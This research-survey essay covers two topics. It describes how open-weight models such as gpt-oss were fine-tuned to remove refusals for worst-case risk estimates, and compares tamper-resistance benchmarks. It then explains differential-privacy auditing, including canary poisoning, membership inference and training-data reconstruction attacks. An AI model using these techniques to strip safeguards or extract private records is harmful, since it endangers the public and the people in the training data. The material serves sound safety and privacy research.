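OpenAI assumed an attacker with far more resources when it assessed gpt-oss. Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harm by measuring how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that a determined attacker would modify the model. Because releasing the weights can't be undone, they wanted to estimate beforehand the most that sophisticated attackers could do with gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity.

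Their simulated attacker has the following resources:

| Resource | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| Skill | Knowledge of machine learning and the ability to collect specialist data |
| Data | Public, internal and machine-generated biology data; 264 hacking puzzles |
| Tools | A web browser, and a terminal for the hacking puzzles |
| Training system | The one OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models |
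| Computing | A budget in the millions of dollars |

The attacker can't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Someone who could would have little need of the release.

The simulated attacker removed nearly all refusals without reducing the model's general abilities. In biology, the fine-tuned model was generally the best of the open-weight models tested. It beat OpenAI's own o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. On four outside tests, it matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. In cybersecurity, further training made no clear difference. No model broke into any of the simulated computer networks without hints.

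OpenAI had rated o3 below its threshold for "High" risk, and these results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release might add slightly to what open-weight models could already do in biology. Since they didn't give the rival open-weight models the same malicious training, the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

Their estimate of the worst case may still be too low. They acknowledge that their data was limited and their tools simple, and that further pretraining on the filtered documents might have improved the model further. It is also unclear how much of the budget was needed. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, so an attacker with a much smaller budget might have achieved a good part of it.

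Few developers have published anything similar. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing what their models could do with the safeguards removed. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with malicious fine-tuning before release.

### Whether to fix the budget

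The stated budgets differ so much that their results can hardly be compared:

| Test | Training allowed | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues, revised version | 500 steps by default | Up to 26 attackers |
| Qi and colleagues, on TAR | 1,000 steps | Six configurations, with repeated runs |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Two kinds of fine-tuning, two runs each |
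| Hossain and colleagues, weaker attacker | 64 steps, 2% harmful data | 40 trials |
| Wallace and colleagues | Millions of dollars of computing | "Mild" tuning for the removal of refusals |

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, want to solve this with a standard test. Every model gets the same 500 steps of fine-tuning, with a check every 100 steps. Dahlgren and Muhamed object to testing only before and after an attack, because a model that holds out for 400 steps is harder to misuse than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up the same. They multiply safety (the error rate on WMDP's biology questions) by capability (the average accuracy on three general tests) at each point $t$, and add up the results:

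$$\text{TRI}=\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

The published scores all lie below 1, so they are evidently averages over the run. Among eleven models, the version of Llama 3 with TAR scored lowest, at 0.145, because it had lost most of its general ability. An undefended model of the same size scored 0.316. Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence against tampering, scored highest, at 0.358. The score therefore doesn't separate a model's resistance to attack from its initial ability.

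The choice of 500 steps can also determine which model ranks higher. Suppose that the product of safety and capability is 0.4 for model A until step 500 and 0.1 afterwards, while for model B it stays at 0.3. A ranks higher over 500 steps but lower over 5,000, where its average falls to 0.13. The number of steps is an unreliable measure of an attack's length, because some steps process more tokens than others. The 500 steps in *TamperTest* cover at most 8.2 million tokens. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 20 times as many steps but about 37 times as many tokens.

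Qi and colleagues use the example of safes to argue that limited security claims are useful. A safe rated "TL-15" withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Every safe can be opened eventually, but the rating still helps, and a defence could likewise come with a clear statement of the tools and effort it withstands. However, a burglar has to work quickly because somebody may come, whereas an attacker who has downloaded a model can work on it for years without being interrupted.

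If the price of computing halved every two years, an attack that costs $100 now would cost $12.50 in six years. A claim that a model resists 10,000 steps of a particular attack would still be true, but many more people could afford to run more steps than that. Better tools are a greater problem because they can make the claim itself false. TAR's resistance to 1,000 steps disappeared when Qi and colleagues used a common training program and a different schedule. Data may become cheaper too. Wallace and colleagues had o3 produce part of their biology training data, which would otherwise have needed more work from experts.

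A fixed budget is the best way to compare two defences in the same year. When deciding whether to release a model, it is better to raise the budget until the safeguard fails and report the steps, tokens, settings tried and cost at that point. Others can then recalculate the cost as prices fall and repeat the test when better attacks appear. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues doubt that current methods can create a meaningful barrier, since even thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars.

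As with ready-made jailbreaks, one attacker can do the work for everyone else. People have already published thousands of open-weight language models fine-tuned to remove their safeguards. A developer therefore has to consider the budget of the best-equipped person who might publish a tampered copy, even if most of the attackers it worries about could not make one themselves.

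## How far results for the strongest attacker carry over to weaker ones

Unlike claims of tamper resistance, the guarantee of differential privacy holds however much computing power an attacker has. It sets a proven limit on what anyone can learn from a model about a single training record, even if they know all the other records. Researchers have also measured how much particular attackers learn from models trained this way. These attackers range from customers who can only send queries to people who can manipulate the whole training run. The gap between the measured figures and the proven limit shows how well a limit for the strongest attacker describes weaker ones.

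### The guarantee and the attacker it assumes

Suppose the datasets $D$ and $D'$ are identical except that one of them has an extra record. A randomised training algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if every such pair, in either order, and every set $S$ of possible outcomes satisfy

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Adding or removing one record therefore changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, plus a small allowance $\delta$, often $10^{-5}$. The factor is about 2.7 for $\varepsilon=1$ and about 3,000 for $\varepsilon=8$.

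One possible outcome is that an attacker who inspects the model declares a certain person's record to be in the training data. The definition therefore limits membership inference too:

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta$$

where TPR and FPR are the attacker's true-positive and false-positive rates. An attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can correctly flag at most 0.27% of members if $\varepsilon=1$. If $\varepsilon=8$, the formula allows 298%, which is no limit at all.

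Because the inequality covers every pair of datasets, it holds against an attacker who knows every record but one, or who made them all up. The usual training method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), comes with a proof that grants the attacker still more. At each step, DP-SGD computes the gradient $g_i$ for every record $i$ in a random batch of $b$ records, shortens any gradient longer than $C$ to length $C$, and adds normally distributed noise $Z$ to the sum. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the weights then change by

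$$\Delta\theta=-\frac{\eta}{b}\Big(Z+\sum_{i=1}^{b} g_i\,\min\{1,\;C/\lVert g_i\rVert\}\Big)$$

The proof adds up what each step could reveal. It therefore assumes the attacker can see the model after every step, knows the starting weights and all the settings, and can even choose the gradient that the extra record contributes. Only the noise and the choice of records for each batch stay secret, and the protection depends on that secrecy.

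*Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) separates the attacker powers that the definition of differential privacy requires from those that only the proof needs. The definition covers worst-case data, while the proof also assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate model, because nobody knew how to get a better bound for deep networks without that assumption.

Developers want to know whether real attackers are much weaker than the strongest attacker, because protecting privacy lowers accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results for CIFAR-10 in which the best private models reached about 60% accuracy at $\varepsilon\approx1$ and needed $\varepsilon\approx8$ to exceed 80%. Models trained without privacy protection exceed 99%. If the risk in practice were much smaller than a proven $\varepsilon$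 of 8 implies, developers could justify adding less noise.

### Turning an attack into a lower bound

Privacy auditing measures the risk from below. The auditor picks a test record, called a canary, trains many models with it and many without it, and runs a membership test on each model. Rearranging the limit on membership inference gives

$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

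If an attacker achieves a true-positive rate of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and $\delta$ is near zero, the algorithm's $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln(0.5/0.05)\approx2.3$. A matching formula gives a second lower bound from the attacker's errors on members, and auditors report the larger of the two.

Since the rates come from a limited number of models, auditors use the cautious ends of their confidence intervals, which can greatly lower the epsilon they can show. When Nasr, Song and colleagues ran 1,000 trials, even a perfect attack couldn't have shown an epsilon above 5.60.

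An audit can prove only a lower bound on how much a model leaks. If the measured $\varepsilon$ exceeds the proven one, the code or the proof must be wrong. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) audited a deliberately faulty program that clipped the average gradient instead of each record's gradient. The program's stated guarantee was $\varepsilon=1.27$, but the audit measured more than 35.

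### Six attackers against one training method

Nasr, Song and colleagues built six attackers of increasing power and tested them on models trained with DP-SGD. They used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Purchase, a collection of shopping records. These are the figures they give in the text:

| Attacker | What the attacker sees | What the attacker chooses | Measured $\varepsilon$ | Proven $\varepsilon$ |
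|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | The final model's outputs | Nothing; the canary is a random record | 0.31 (CIFAR-10) | 4 |
| Fixed poison | The final model | The canary | Within about a factor of 10 of the proven value | Several values |
| Fixed poison, all models | The model after every step | The canary | 0.25 (Purchase) | 2 |
| Adaptive poison | The model after every step | A new canary at every step | 0.37 (Purchase) | 2 |
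| Gradient | The model after every step | The canary's gradient | 0.3 | 1 |
| Dataset | The model after every step | The gradient, all the other data and the settings | 3.6 | 4 |

The attacker with query access only checks whether the model has a low loss on the record. On the digits, this worked barely better than chance. The poisoning attacker uses shadow models, trained with the developer's own settings, to craft a record that will noticeably change the model. The gradient attacker picks weights that training barely moves, pushes some up and others down, and later looks for the difference.

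The last attacker removes everything that could hide this signal. It fills the dataset with examples that the starting model already labels perfectly, so their gradients are zero, and sets the learning rate to zero so that the noise can't move the model. No developer would train a model this way, but the test shows that the proven bound is nearly exact for an attacker with every power the proof allows. Proving a better bound would therefore require assuming a weaker attacker.

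The other rows are harder to interpret because they mix datasets and proven values, and because the small number of trials lowers the measured figures. The attacker with query access had a true-positive rate of 1.7% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%, which would give $\ln(0.017/0.002)\approx2.1$ if the rates were exact. But with 1,000 models of each kind, the true rates could plausibly be as close as 1.0% and 0.7%, which lowers the bound to about 0.3.

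### Weak attackers or weak attacks

A gap between the proven and measured figures could mean that the attacker is too weak to do more harm, or that the auditor used a poor attack. Write $\varepsilon_K$ for the leakage to an attacker with powers $K$ who uses the best possible attack, and $\hat\varepsilon_K$ for the figure an audit gives. The gap is then

$$\varepsilon_{\text{proven}}-\hat\varepsilon_K=\big[\varepsilon_{\text{proven}}-\varepsilon_K\big]+\big[\varepsilon_K-\hat\varepsilon_K\big]$$

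A developer can rely only on the first bracket, because somebody may find a better attack that reduces the second to zero. Nobody can observe $\varepsilon_K$ directly, but if later auditors get a higher figure for an attacker with the same powers, the second bracket must have shrunk by the amount of the increase.

In the earlier tests, an attacker who saw every update and chose the canary's gradient measured a privacy loss of less than 1 on CIFAR-10, where the proven limit was 8. Within two years, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues gave an attacker the same powers, again with ordinary training data, and measured about 7.1. The increase came largely from better statistics. On one of their networks, the older formula gave 3.6, a new formula gave 5.8 with the same kind of confidence interval, and a Bayesian interval raised this to 7.1.

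The new formula uses the fact that the noise in DP-SGD is normally distributed. The auditor first estimates how far apart the two distributions lie, in standard deviations. If $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and FNR is the share of members the attack misses, the distance is

$$\mu=\Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR})-\Phi^{-1}(\text{FNR})$$

The auditor then converts that distance to $\varepsilon$. In the example with a true-positive rate of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, $\mu=1.645-0=1.645$. For $\delta=10^{-5}$ this gives $\varepsilon\approx7.9$, while the older formula gives 2.3 from the same error rates. An attacker who demanded much stronger evidence before declaring a record a member would have a far lower ratio of false positives to true positives, but such strong evidence is so rare that an auditor would need an enormous number of trials to measure that ratio.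 Knowing the shape of the noise lets the auditor calculate it from common cases. Each training step also counts as a separate observation, so two training runs were enough.

The new tests also gave higher results for a less powerful attacker, who sees every update but has to supply records instead of gradients. With a large residual network, this attacker came close to the proven value for $\varepsilon$ below 10. In 2021 the adaptive poisoner, with much the same powers, reached only 0.37 out of 2. The low figures for attackers who see every update were therefore mostly due to weak tests.

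Such attackers exist in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by exchanging updates, so some of them can see intermediate models and submit their own gradients. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) describes a "practical" attacker who reads only the messages sent to the server, and even this attacker sees the noisy average update in every round.

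### Attackers who see only the final model

Most developers release only a finished model or access to it. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues tested an attacker who plants one record and sees only the finished model, training 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without it. The highest leakage they measured was about 1.6, against a proven limit of 8, and they could not show any leakage on a dataset of random images. Better statistical methods had nearly closed the gap between measured leakage and the proven limit for attackers who see every update, but most of the gap remained for this weaker attacker.

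Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, narrowed it by letting the attacker choose the starting weights. They first trained a network on similar data without privacy, so that ordinary records already fitted well and produced small gradients in the private training that followed. The canary's gradient then stood out. At a proven $\varepsilon$ of 10, with 200 models per audit, they measured:

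| Starting weights | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random, but known to the attacker | 3.41 | 0.69 |
| Chosen by the attacker | 6.48 | 4.96 |

This is weaker evidence than the result for attackers who see every update, because the attacker gained the power to choose the starting weights as well as a better method. That power is plausible, since anyone who publishes a model that others fine-tune has it. The DP-SGD guarantee covers this case because its proof holds for any starting weights.

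When they fine-tuned only the last layer of a public network, the gap almost disappeared even without that extra power. With ordinary starting weights for that layer, the measured figure was 7.69 or 9.19 out of 10 (the paper gives both), and choosing the weights added little. Training one layer is a much simpler problem than training a whole network, and in this case an attacker who sees only the result can apparently learn nearly as much as the proof allows. But both experiments used all the data at every step, so the attackers didn't have to cope with random batches.

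*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) examines whether hiding the intermediate models protects privacy. The attacker knows the architecture, the loss, the starting weights, the other records and the batches, and fixes a sequence of gradients before training begins. In the simplest version, the attacker puts the whole permitted gradient into one randomly chosen weight and checks after training how far that weight has moved. In a large network, the other records' gradients are spread over so many weights that they hardly affect the chosen one.

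When the attacker inserted the chosen gradient at every step, the measured $\varepsilon$ matched the proven bound, so hiding the intermediate models gave no protection. When the attacker inserted it only every fifth or twenty-fifth step, the attack still did much better than planting a mislabelled image, but it no longer reached the bound because noise built up between insertions.

To find out whether a stronger attacker could reach the proven value, Cebere and colleagues also let the attacker design the loss so that one early gradient would steer every later step. The audit matched the proven value again when the batch was large relative to the noise, but a gap remained when the batch was small, which suggests that hiding the intermediate models does protect people in that case. These gradients may be impossible for any real record to produce, so the results are better evidence of what a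 general proof can guarantee than of the risk to a typical customer's data.

Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, estimate how large the real protection might be. They pretend that the loss is linear, in which case the final model is just the starting point plus a sum of gradients and noise. If the canary enters each of $T$ steps with probability $q$, and the noise in each step has standard deviation $\sigma$, the attacker has to tell apart

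$$\mathrm{Binomial}(T,q)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2T)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2T)$$

For example, with 100 steps, $q=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$, the canary adds about 10 to a total whose noise also has a standard deviation of 10. This attacker sees only the total, while an attacker who saw every step could examine the hundred contributions separately. The resulting $\varepsilon$ is always lower than the standard one.

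No attack exceeded this estimate in their realistic tests. For Google's language model Gemma 2, fine-tuned on a set of conversations, the proven $\varepsilon$ was 8, the estimate was 6.0 and the audit measured 2.1. If the estimate is right, the attacker's weaker position accounts for at least 2 of the 5.9 points between the proven and measured values, and a better attack could close up to 3.9.

The estimate isn't a guarantee, and Steinke and colleagues constructed cases in which it is too low. In one, the data makes the final model encode the whole course of training. Their tests also suggest that attacks on final models are still immature, because planting a whole gradient gives the attacker more control than planting a record but worked less well with ordinary training data.

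The proven figure therefore probably overstates the risk from attackers who see only the final model of a deep network trained in random batches. The size of the overstatement is unknown, because the measured figures lie far below even the estimate of Steinke and colleagues. A developer who trains at a proven $\varepsilon$ of 8 and reports a measured 2 has usefully shown that the known attacks are weak, but not that the true $\varepsilon$ is 2.

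A recent defence by Modi and colleagues adds a filter to DP-SGD that scores each record using the privately trained model and drops outliers during training. They prove that the filter leaves the guaranteed $\varepsilon$ unchanged. The measured $\varepsilon$ fell to about zero in a wide range of existing tests that plant a record (a canary), with little loss of accuracy. Those tests mostly plant a mislabelled or otherwise odd image, which is what such a filter catches. Modi and colleagues also designed canaries to get past the filter, and the filter still lowered the measured leakage. They conclude that either the true leakage is smaller than the theory predicts or auditors need stronger tests, but their experiments can't settle which.

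### Reconstructing a record when all the others are known

In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) study an attacker who tries to recover one training record. This is harder than inferring membership, which is a single bit of information. Their informed attacker has every other training record, the final weights and the training algorithm with all its settings. They call this attacker unrealistic and use it as a worst case.

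For simple models the attack is exact. When training has reached the minimum, the gradients of all the records add up to zero, so the missing record's gradient must cancel the others. Take a line fitted to three points, $y=0.5+0.5x$, when the attacker knows the points $(0,0)$ and $(1,2)$. The line is 0.5 too high at the first and 1 too low at the second, so the known errors are $0.5$ and $-1$. All the errors must sum to zero, and so must the errors multiplied by $x$. The missing error $r$ and position $x$ therefore satisfy

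$$0.5-1+r=0,\qquad 0.5\cdot0-1\cdot1+r\,x=0$$

which gives $r=0.5$ and $x=2$. The line passes through 1.5 there, so the missing point is $(2,1)$. The attack works just as well on a model that doesn't overfit.

Neural networks have no such formula. The attacker instead trains thousands of shadow models, each on the known data plus one different image, and then trains another network to work out the extra image from a model's weights. Balle and colleagues measured the average squared error per pixel and counted the attack as successful if it beat the most similar image the attacker already had:

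| What the attacker has | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar image already held | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Final weights and starting weights | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Final model's raw scores and starting weights | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Final weights, but not the starting weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The attack was weaker but still succeeded when the attacker saw the model's raw scores instead of its weights. It failed when the starting weights were hidden, and on the digits even 5 million shadow models didn't help. The successful attacker would usually be called "black-box" and the unsuccessful one "white-box", although the white-box attacker is supposed to be the stronger of the two. An attacker would know the starting weights if the developer had fine-tuned a public model. Extra images from another collection, CIFAR-100, worked about as well for the attacker as images from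 CIFAR-10. The networks were small, and the one for CIFAR-10 was right only about 40% of the time, so the figures may not apply to large models.

Differential privacy stopped this attack on the digits even with a large $\varepsilon$ and hardly any loss of accuracy. Balle and colleagues explain why with a simple bound. If an attacker who ignores the model would succeed with probability at most $\kappa$, then for $\delta=0$ the informed attacker succeeds with probability at most

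$$\kappa\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

If an attacker starts with a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a record well enough, $\varepsilon=8$ keeps their success rate below 0.3%. The same $\varepsilon$ gives no useful limit if the attacker has already narrowed the record down to two candidates. The protection from a proven $\varepsilon$ therefore depends on what the attacker wants and already knows about the person, as well as on their access to the model.

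An attacker may know that someone is in the data and want to learn, for instance, which of two diagnoses that person's record contains. Changing one diagnosis to the other amounts to removing a record and adding a different one, so the factor in the guarantee can rise from $e^{\varepsilon}$ to $e^{2\varepsilon}$, or from 2.7 to 7.4 at $\varepsilon=1$. *Beyond Membership* (2025) designs audits for this kind of swap, with an attacker who sees only the final model.
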